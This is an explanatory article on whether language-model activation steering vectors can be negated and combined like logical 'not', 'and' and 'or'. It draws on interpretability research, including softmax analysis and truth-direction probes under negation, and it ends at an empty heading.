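# Can activation steering vectors be negated and combined like logical statements?

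## What is activation steering, and what would it mean for it to follow logic?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording its instructions, and it takes little compute. While the model computes its next word, the operator adds a fixed list of numbers to the numbers inside it. One such list makes the text more cheerful, another makes the model refuse more requests, and another turns almost any conversation to weddings. If adding the list for "happy" makes text happy, subtracting it might make text "not happy", and adding the lists for "happy" and "formal" together might make text that is both. A developer could then ask for text that is honest and kind but not flattering by adding the first two lists and subtracting the third. Whether this works depends on how models store concepts and on what "not" and "and" mean when applied to a stream of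 text.

### From activations to steering vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model common in early steering work) and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute a change, then adds that change to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. A vector that a person adds at layer 6 can therefore have an effect, because it becomes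 part of the running total and every later layer computes with it.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + c·v, where v is the steering vector and c, the coefficient, is a number that sets the steering strength. A coefficient of 2 adds twice the vector, and a negative coefficient subtracts it.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) described an early method that needed only two prompts. The researchers ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model with the love-minus-hate vector added continued with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2%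 to more than 90%.

Two prompts differ in many incidental ways, though, so most later work averages over a larger set. The usual method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (1, 3) for happy texts and (0, 2) for texts that are not happy. The steering vector is then (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Adding it once to an activation at (0, 2) gives (1, 3), the happy average. Adding it twice gives (2, 4), which overshoots that average. Subtracting it once from (1, 3) gives (0, 2) again.

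Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason to prefer this recipe. They consider pairs of activations, h₊ from a response with the behaviour and h₋ from one without it, and look for the single vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared distance between the shifted activation h₋ + v and its partner h₊. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = average of (h₊ − h₋), which is the difference of means. Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model mostly support this choice. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the steered model chose the target answer 90% of the time with this recipe and between 64% and 80% of the time with three others.

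The guarantee covers only the average pair, so single examples can still land far from their targets. It also applies only to activations that start in the "without" group, and in ordinary use activations start in many different places.

### Why concepts might add and subtract

The idea that vector arithmetic could track meaning goes back to word vectors in the early 2010s, where king − man + woman came out close to queen. The modern version, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation for a passage involving concepts C₁ to Cₙ as the sum of their vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. The activation for a cheerful wedding speech, for example, would be c(happy) + c(wedding) + everything else. Steering arithmetic is appealing because, if this is right,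 a concept can be added or removed by adding or subtracting its vector.

Under the hypothesis, subtracting a concept's vector has a clear meaning only when the concept is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah reduces the hypothesis to two properties, "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling". The scaling starts at zero, where the concept is absent, and a longer vector represents more of the concept. Neither property defines a negative amount. Subtracting c(happy) from a wedding speech that contains it leaves a wedding speech with no particular cheer. But a tax form has no happiness to remove, so subtracting c(happy) from it gives a point that the hypothesis by itself does not assign to any concept.

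How far the hypothesis holds depends on the version, since *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". A strong version holds that every concept is stored as a direction, and a weak version that only some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. This arrangement shows how negating a vector can differ from logical negation. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle centred at zero, minus Monday points between Thursday and Friday, while "not Monday" means any of the other six days.

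The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since any failed case can be counted among the concepts that the word "some" leaves out. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of dataset can change the result, as in their example of a well-known set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also note that the mathematical results that derive linear structure apply to a model's final layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers, where nobody has a comparable proof.

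A concept vector is a direction that separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it, but a vector can separate them well and still have little effect when added to a model's activations. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on the Big Five personality traits that found directions that detected the traits well but were less effective for steering. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives a reason to expect such results. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream but computes that output with non-linear functions, so a vector added at one layer changes all the later contributions in ways that no simple formula predicts. Even though two vectors add exactly, their effects on the text may not, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

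### What "not happy" can mean

Someone who asks a model for replies that are not happy could mean three things. They might want the opposite, which is sad replies. They might want the complement, which is any reply that isn't happy, whether sad, angry or neutral. Or they might want silence on the subject, with mood left out of the conversation altogether. Each would call for a very different chatbot. A funeral home, for example, wants a chatbot that isn't cheerful but doesn't want a sad one, and a developer who wants less flattery doesn't want insults.

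Philosophers have long distinguished contradictories from contraries. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) is "He is happy" and "He is sad". The complement of "happy" is therefore its contradictory, while the opposite and silence are only contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) explains that a statement has just one contradictory, up to rewording, but may have several contraries. For example, "I believe you" is incompatible with believing the reverse, with being undecided, and with never having thought about the matter. Everyday English blurs the distinction, because "not happy" usually conveys "rather unhappy", while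 "not sad" doesn't shift in a similar way. As a result, anyone who collects examples by asking for "not happy" text may well get gloomy text.

The ambiguity enters steering when someone chooses the examples "without" the concept. Turner and colleagues alone used three kinds. Their love vector subtracts an opposite, "Hate", one wedding vector subtracts a denial, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and another subtracts a blank prompt. Recent papers also differ. The negative prompts in *Persona Matters* (2026) elicit the opposite of each trait, while those in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, elicit "opposite or neutral behavior". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions. They then took the average activation for each emotion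 and subtracted the average over all of them. The zero point of their happy vector is therefore an average emotional story, which need not be neutral.

These choices produce different vectors. In the two-number example, suppose neutral texts average (0, 2). If sad texts average (−1, 1), then sad, neutral and happy lie on one line. Subtracting (1, 1) from the happy average, (1, 3), gives the neutral average, and subtracting it again gives the sad one. But if sad texts average (−1, 3), happy minus sad is (2, 0), which points in a different direction from happy minus neutral. Subtracting (1, 1) twice from the happy average still gives (−1, 1), but that is no longer the average of any group in the example. Finding out which of these layouts a model has requires measuring its activations.

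The complement of a concept such as happiness poses a different problem because it is a region, not a single location. It includes sad texts, angry texts and neutral ones such as tax forms. A fixed shift moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, so it is better suited to moving activations toward a particular location than to moving them anywhere outside a region. Projection removal, which deletes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, is closer to removing information about the concept.

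### A test with four cells

Logical words like "and" and "or" apply to statements, not vectors. We therefore have to turn each word into a claim about what the model writes before we can ask whether steering follows logic. If concept A is a happy tone and concept B is the topic of weddings, every output shows both, only A, only B, or neither. Conjunction ("A and B") is the claim that outputs show both concepts, disjunction ("A or B") that they show at least one, and exclusion ("A but not B") that they show A and lack B.

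There is a natural ideal for each operation. Take the outputs of the unsteered model, throw away those that break the condition, and keep the rest in their old proportions. Suppose that of 100 unsteered outputs 5 are happy and about weddings, 25 are only happy, 15 are only about weddings and 55 are neither. Perfect steering would then give these percentages:

| Operation | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
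|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5 | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| A and B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 11 | 56 | 33 | 0 |
| A but not B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Not A | 0 | 0 | 21 | 79 |

No real vector will reach these figures, but the direction of change in each cell is a fair test. Adding two vectors acts as "and" if the "both" cell grows and the other three shrink. If all three cells that contain A or B grow and only "neither" shrinks, the sum acts more like "or". For "not A", weddings should stay as common among the remaining outputs as they were before (21 to 79 is the old ratio of 15 to 55), a requirement that is easy to overlook. A vector that removes happiness but also makes weddings less common among those outputs does more than negate A.

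Separate scores for A and B cannot replace the four cells, because they don't show how often both concepts appear in the same output. If steering with both vectors yields 50 outputs that are only happy and 50 that are only about weddings, each concept scores 50%, just as it would if half the outputs had both concepts and half had neither. The first result is a total failure of conjunction, while the second is a partial success. This matters in practice because developers who want several traits at once usually combine single-trait vectors. Reports so far are mixed. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites one success with nearly perpendicular vectors and another study in which personality directions depended on one another.

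The filtering ideal does not work when a cell starts out empty. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It would almost never write prose that is both eloquent and mathematical, so filtering its outputs would return almost nothing. Adding both vectors might still activate the two abilities together. The evidence for conjunction would then be a rise in the "both" cell from near zero, which filtering ordinary outputs cannot produce. The same cells apply to function vectors, which trigger a task such as translation instead of a trait, if A and B stand for tasks.

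Testing negation requires finer labels than the four cells provide. When happy outputs disappear, a grader has to record whether sad or neutral ones replaced them, because both count as "not A". Some popular tests cannot distinguish the two. The multiple-choice questions that Im and Li used offer only the target behaviour and its opposite, so a model that moves away from one answer has to move toward the other.

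Steering strong enough to wreck the model's sentences will also look like excellent negation, because gibberish is neither happy nor about weddings. Even moderate steering makes text somewhat less fluent. When Turner and colleagues used a vector to make Meta's OPT model less toxic, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. A count of the cells therefore means little unless the grader first excludes outputs that no longer make sense.

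## Which logical laws can vector addition and subtraction obey?

Grading outputs shows how one vector behaves in one model, but we can answer part of the question without a model by comparing the laws of addition and subtraction with the laws of logic. The natural proposal is to represent "A and B" as a + b and "not A" as −a, where a and b are the steering vectors for concepts A and B. The zero vector, which leaves the model unchanged, then represents an instruction that requires nothing.

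### Plus and minus against the laws of logic

| Law | In logic | In vectors | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "A and B" = "B and A" | a + b = b + a | Yes |
| Double negation | "not not A" = A | −(−a) = a | Yes |
| Repetition | "A and A" = A | a + a = 2a | No |
| Contradiction | "A and not A" is never true | a − a = 0, no steering | No |
| De Morgan | "A or B" = "not (not A and not B)" | −(−a − b) = a + b | Only if "or" equals "and" |

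Vector addition breaks the logical law that repeating a statement changes nothing. In logic, asking for a happy reply twice is the same as asking once, but adding the steering vector a twice gives 2a, which steers twice as hard as a. This happens for every concept, however its vector is computed, because only the zero vector equals its own double. Rescaling every sum to a standard length would fix this, but it would break the law that the grouping of terms doesn't matter. With three perpendicular vectors of length 1, c gets more weight than a if a and b are combined first, and less weight than a if b and c are combined first.

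Vector addition also fails to represent contradiction. No text is both happy and not happy, so a filter for such texts would return nothing. But if a is the vector for "happy" and −a is the vector for "not happy", their sum is a − a = 0, and adding zero leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The zero vector therefore has to represent both a condition that every text meets and a condition that no text meets.

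The failure of De Morgan's law probably matters most in practice. The law defines "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)", which in vectors is −(−a − b) = a + b, the same vector as "A and B". Likewise, "not both A and B" is −(a + b), which equals −a − b, the vector for "neither A nor B". Suppose a developer likes jokes and medical advice but doesn't want jokes in medical advice. The only vector this arithmetic gives for "not both" is the one for no jokes and no medical advice.

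Vector addition resembles weighing evidence more than it resembles logic. A jury becomes more confident when a second witness agrees with the first, but two equally credible witnesses who contradict each other leave its confidence unchanged. The last step of a language model's computation shows why the comparison fits.

### What a sum does at the last layer

After the last layer, the model scores each token y in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation h and a stored vector w_y, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The probability p(y) is therefore proportional to e^(w_y·h).

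Adding a to h adds w_y·a to the logit of y, which multiplies the token's weight by e^(w_y·a). Adding b as well multiplies it by e^(w_y·b), and subtracting a vector divides instead. If p_a and p_b are the distributions that the two vectors produce separately, their sum produces

p_(a+b)(y) ∝ p_a(y) · p_b(y) / p(y),

where ∝ means "proportional to".

A product resembles "and", because a token needs a large factor from both vectors to gain the most. How close the resemblance is depends on the strength of the steering. Take the earlier example of a happy tone (A) and weddings (B), and treat its four cells as four possible next tokens. Let a multiply the weight of happy tokens by k and let b do the same for wedding tokens, so that a token with both properties gains a factor of k². The percentages are then as follows, rounded:

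| Steering | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| a + b, k = 4 | 27 | 34 | 20 | 19 |
| a + b, k = 100 | 92 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Average of p_a and p_b, k = 100 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 2 |

When k is between 1 and 11, all three cells that contain A or B grow, which matches "or". Above 11, only the "both" cell grows. The same sum of vectors is therefore closer to "or" when steering is weak and closer to "and" when it is strong.

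A reliable "or" needs the average in the last row, because a token then needs a high probability under only one of the two distributions. Image generation allows a direct test because researchers there combine whole distributions. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) trained separate models for the position and the colour of an object in simple rendered scenes. Multiplying the two distributions gave the requested position in 80% of images and the requested colour in 81%. These were scored separately, so the share with both right could be from 61% to 80%. Adding the distributions for two positions put the object at the first position in 43% of images and at the second in 41%.

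In general, no steering vector can produce such an average. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) shows why with four words. The vectors for king, queen, woman and man tend to form a parallelogram, with king + woman = queen + man. The logits of king and woman then have the same total as those of queen and man for any activation, so king and woman cannot both outscore the other two. Steering only replaces one activation with another, so the same limit applies. In the paper's example, a jester must decide whether to bow first to "the woman or the king", and GPT-2 gives king 70%, queen 15% and woman 5%. Real word vectors form the parallelogram only approximately, which loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. A weighted average of several softmaxes, the design that *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced,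 can rank both words above the other two.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in practice in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, which adds and subtracts the log-probabilities of differently prompted versions of a model. For example, subtracting 0.6 times an adult-sounding version from a child-friendly one produced a fairy tale that sounded more like a child's. But a sum can hardly raise a token that one version gives a very low probability, so they built a separate "union" operation that takes the larger of the two log-probabilities for each token. A developer can also get "or" without new mathematics by choosing a or b at random for each reply, which over many replies gives exactly the average of the two distributions over whole texts.

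### What two theorems from 2026 guarantee

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study the straight line between two final activations. Each point on the line gives a weighted product of the distributions at the two ends. They prove that this product is the best compromise under a measure that heavily penalises any token likely in the compromise but unlikely at one of the ends. The midpoint therefore keeps what both ends favour, "behaving like an AND operator". Averaging the distributions instead gives a path that behaves like "or", but this path is generally curved in activation space.

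One of their examples shows what this "and" does with incompatible concepts, using MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. A picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't satisfy both descriptions, since no dog is entirely black and entirely white. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) reports the same effect with points on a plane. Samples from the product of two distributions with peaks in different places fell on a ring between the peaks, where neither distribution had a peak.

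Park and colleagues' main theorem concerns exchanging a concept for its opposite. If a model is about to complete "He is my" and someone steers it from male to female, probability should move from "father" to "mother", while the probability of "friend" stays the same. Ordinary addition often changes the probabilities of unrelated outputs too. When it was used to steer from cat to dog, the top match was briefly a picture containing both animals. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the concept's direction to the average word vector under the current distribution, then looks for the activation that yields this new average. They prove that dual steering reaches a chosen level of the target concept with the least change to everything else.

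The proof assumes that a linear classifier can predict the concept's probability perfectly from any activation, that a best solution exists, and that the choice between male and female is independent of the rest of the content. In tests on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, dual steering preserved other content better than ordinary addition, even where the classifier was imperfect. However, dual steering still moves the activation toward an opposite concept, and the theorem covers only the last layer.

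The other theorem, from *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026), is about several skills at once. The method starts with a base model and several "experts", each a copy of the base model trained further on one task. It multiplies the base model's next-token distribution by p_expert / p_base for every expert. With two experts this gives p₁ · p₂ / p_base, the same formula as for adding two steering vectors.

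The combination provably works if each expert differs from the base model only on its own stretch of the text, no two stretches overlap, and the models rule out the same tokens. At every step, all the ratios except possibly one then equal 1 and drop out. An example would be a proof that needs one trigonometric identity and later another.

Their experiment combined a mathematics expert and a coding expert, both made from Gemma 2 2B:

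| Benchmark | Base model | Coding expert | Mathematics expert | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combination kept most of the mathematical skill and coded better than the coding expert. But quality fell sharply with more than two experts, apparently because the models became unstable in when they ended a text.

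This result works well for skills used one at a time, but a happy wedding speech has to be happy and about weddings in the same sentences. Both ratios then differ from 1 at once, so the theorem no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues extend it to cases such as two writing styles by assuming that some smooth, reversible change of coordinates separates the concepts. Nobody knows whether such a change exists for a typical pair of traits. Multiplying token by token also differs from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts. The model rescales the products at every step so that they sum to 100%, so a token can get the highest probability even if every likely continuation has only one of the two traits.

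### Why earlier layers need not follow the product rule

The product formula is exact only for a vector added right before the final dot products, and most steering happens many layers earlier. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the final activation of a steered model as LN(h + αv + R(α)). LN is normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size, α is the coefficient on the steering vector v, and R(α) is the total change that steering causes in the later layers' outputs. When two steering vectors are added, the change they cause together in those outputs need not equal the sum of the changes each causes alone.

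Normalisation also means that adding one vector can weaken another, even if their concepts are unrelated. If a and b are perpendicular, equally long and large enough to dominate the activation, rescaling leaves each at about 71% of the size it would have had alone.

As the coefficient α grows, the normalised activation comes to depend only on v, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the prompt stops mattering. When they steered toward joy with a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". They also analyse a simplified model without the later layers or normalisation. There, a large negative coefficient puts all the probability on the tokens most typical of texts without the concept relative to texts with it, which produces an opposite extreme rather than the complement. In the same model, subtracting a small multiple of the vector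 raises the prediction error as much as adding it does, because the increase is proportional to α².

In some middle layers, though, steering does behave like added evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things typical of personas such as a narcissist. They varied the steering coefficient and the number of example answers in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), adds a term proportional to the steering coefficient and another for the examples. Across five personas, its predictions for coefficients not used in the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

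Under such a rule, if a concept starts at a probability of 10% and its vector adds 2 to the log-odds, adding the vector once raises the probability to 45%, adding it twice raises it to 86%, and subtracting it once lowers it to 1.5%. The rule failed at large coefficients, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. The yes/no questions, like Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, cannot distinguish an opposite from a complement.

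### Deriving the complement

To find out what a proper "not" would look like, start with a yes/no concept and a probe, which is a classifier that reads the concept from an activation. Let the probe give the concept the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + s)), where w is its weight vector and s a constant. The complement then has probability 1 − p. The steepest way to raise the logarithm of that probability is to follow its gradient,

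∇ log(1 − p) = −p·w.

The step points in the same direction as subtraction, so reading "not" as "minus" is right about direction (although w comes from a probe and need not match the difference of means). But the step's length depends on p. For a cheerful speech with p = 0.9 the step is −0.9w, and for a tax form with p = 0.01 it is only −0.01w. The step shrinks as the concept disappears, while subtracting a fixed vector keeps moving the activation toward the opposite.

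Researchers in image generation have derived and tested the same idea. Diffusion models make images by removing noise in many small steps, and users can supply a "negative prompt" whose influence the model subtracts at each step. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed subtraction with −(p/(1 − p))·∇ log p. For the probe above, ∇ log p is (1 − p)·w, so this also equals −p·w.

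In a one-dimensional example with a known answer, fading subtraction reproduced the right distribution and fixed subtraction failed. Both methods could remove the egg from pictures of an English breakfast. When the negative prompt was an unrelated city skyline, fixed subtraction still changed the breakfast, while fading subtraction left it nearly untouched. The comparison covered only five prompts, and no object classifier was used to confirm the removals.

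Later work has adjusted the weight p/(1 − p). *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that the weight becomes extremely sensitive when p is close to 1, so programmers have to cap it. A linear probe avoids this problem because the factor 1 − p cancels, so the step is never longer than w. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) adds a separate setting for how sharply the push switches on. A diffusion model has one advantage over steering because its ordinary denoising steps keep pulling the picture back toward realistic images.

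Negation also depends on the alternatives. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) notes that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise. Du and colleagues make the same point with the remark that "the opposite of alive may be dead, but not inanimate". With several classes, the alternatives enter the gradient. Let class j have vector w_j and softmax probability p_j, and let m be the average of the vectors of all classes except k, weighted by their probabilities. For a softmax, ∇ log p_k = (1 − p_k)(w_k − m), and the factor 1 − p_k cancels as before, which leaves

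∇ log(1 − p_k) = p_k · (m − w_k).

The step moves away from class k and toward the alternatives that are already likely. Because m changes with the activation, no fixed vector matches this step everywhere.

Subtracting a concept's vector is different from excluding the concept. For example, a model about to name a colour might have logits of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green. Blue's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, −0.2 with red's vector and 0.8 with green's, so green resembles blue and red doesn't. Subtracting blue's vector twice lowers blue's logit to 0, but it also raises red's to 1.4 and lowers green's to −1.6.

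| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Blue excluded, the rest in proportion | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Blue's vector subtracted twice | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Blue's vector subtracted five times | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| A vector fitted to all three colours, added eight times | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Excluding blue should triple the probability of green, but subtracting its vector cuts that probability by more than half. Red goes from 2.7 times as likely as green to 20 times as likely. Subtracting the vector five times gives almost all the probability to red, the colour least like blue.

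The last row uses a better vector, (0.38, 1). With blue at (1, 0), green at (0.8, 0.6) and red at (−0.2, 0.98), its dot product is 0.90 with both red and green but only 0.38 with blue, so adding it favours red and green equally. Finding this vector requires the vectors of all three colours, not just blue's.

The gradient falls between the two methods. Its first step lowers blue's logit by 0.62 and green's by 0.15, while a subtraction that lowers blue's by the same amount lowers green's by 0.50. But the gradient follows the fastest way out of blue, which need not affect the other colours equally. If red were at (−0.2, −0.98) instead, with the same resemblance to blue, the first step would lower green's logit by 0.72, more than it would lower blue's.

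A fitted vector like the one in the table is unlikely to exist for a whole vocabulary. To keep the remaining tokens' relative probabilities unchanged, it would need the same dot product with each of their word vectors. GPT-2-XL has about 50,000 tokens but only 1,600 numbers in each activation, so only the zero vector meets all these conditions, unless the word vectors happen to be arranged in a way that allows another solution. Even at the last layer, a fixed vector can express "anything but blue" exactly for a short list of colours but only approximately for the full vocabulary.

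## How do models themselves represent "not", "and" and "or"?

Logical words are common in ordinary text, and a model has to account for them to predict what comes next. "The soup was not hot" leads to different sentences from "The soup was hot", although both mention heat. A vector learned from one kind of sentence may therefore fail on the other, yet steering arithmetic relies on a concept having the same vector whatever words surround it.

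Most research on this question concerns truth, because adding "not" to a simple factual statement reverses its truth value. Researchers therefore know whether each sentence is true, and can test whether a direction learned from sentences without "not" still separates true statements from false ones when they contain "not".

### Finding a truth direction

Researchers typically run a model on a thousand or more simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They record the activation near the end of each statement, where it can carry information about the whole statement. To get a truth direction, they either take the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements or train a probe to tell the two apart.

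*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because doing so helps them predict later text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The paper's one-layer model memorised individual facts quickly but learned to separate true from false much more slowly.

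Early truth probes did badly on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks to predict whether a sentence is true from the internal activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data, then on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would score about 50%.

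| Layer | Science facts | Negated science facts | Company facts | Negated company facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 72% | 56% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 77% | 46% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 74% | 43% |

Five of the six results on negated statements are worse than guessing. Adding the original science facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on negated science facts to only 53–60%.

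Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe using the logic of negation instead of labels. The probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1 and lie far apart. The trained probes met this requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. They had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the requirement as well as detecting truth does, so obeying a logical law is not enough to identify the concept a probe has learned.

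### Why "not" can reverse the direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced these failures to a second direction. The first, a general truth direction, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The second, a polarity direction, also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement is negated. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, obtains both from a two-by-two design. The sum of the truth directions for affirmative statements (d_aff) and negated statements (d_neg) gives the general direction, and their difference gives the polarity direction.

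With a factor of one half, this means d_aff = g + q and d_neg = g − q, where g is the general part and q the polarity part. When a probe built from d_aff scores negated statements, the gap between the average true one and the average false one is proportional to

d_aff · d_neg = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖².

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than q and gets the answers backwards if q is longer. If they are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score. For example, let g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2). Then d_aff is (1, 2), d_neg is (1, −2), and their dot product is −3. The probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, even though the first coordinate alone would classify every statement correctly.

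The polarity direction may track something like association. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that a model could represent how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, which would be the same in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Similarly, the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negations.

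All three cases of the formula occurred in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. For statements with "larger than" and statements with "smaller than", the false-to-true directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one.

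Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements scored close to 1 on new affirmative statements and about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. After that, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, and the probe trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too.

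The two-direction account therefore applies to one stage of the computation. In the early layers, this model has not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. By the middle layers it has, and what remains mostly represents whether the whole statement is true.

Layer depth can't explain all the reversals, because Levinstein and Herrmann still found them when they read the last layers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, emphasize differences between models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, passed on four in Llama-3.1-8B and passed on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

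A simple remedy is to include negated statements when computing the vector. If affirmative and negated statements count equally, the polarity part cancels and the average of d_aff and d_neg is g. The lie detector in *Truth is Universal* is trained on both kinds of statement and estimates both directions. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and lies told by models in more realistic scenarios with 95%, while ordinary logistic regression scored 79% on those scenarios. A "happy" vector built only from sentences without "not" might have the same problem, since it could respond to the word "happy" in "not happy".

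Other changes of context also affect the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original in early and middle layers.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements treats "not true" as "false", although "not true" also covers statements that a model has no basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote such statements using invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, standard two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false.

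As with happy, neutral and sad texts, subtraction leads through the middle group only if all three groups lie on one line.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one direction to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. If "neither" statements lay midway on a line between true and false, these directions would be exact opposites and would span one dimension. For the most accurate probe, the two had an effective dimension of 1.93 out of a possible 2. This suggests that models represent "neither" separately from "true" and "false", so −(true) is not the direction for "false", let alone "not true".

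However, the angle depends on how they defined the directions. Three groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle would give directions 120 degrees apart, even if nothing unusual separated true from false. Because every "neither" statement used invented names, the probe may also partly detect unfamiliar words. The choice of examples for "not true" can also affect the result. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the boundary of "true" moves when the definition changes.

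### Do truth directions work on "and" and "or"?

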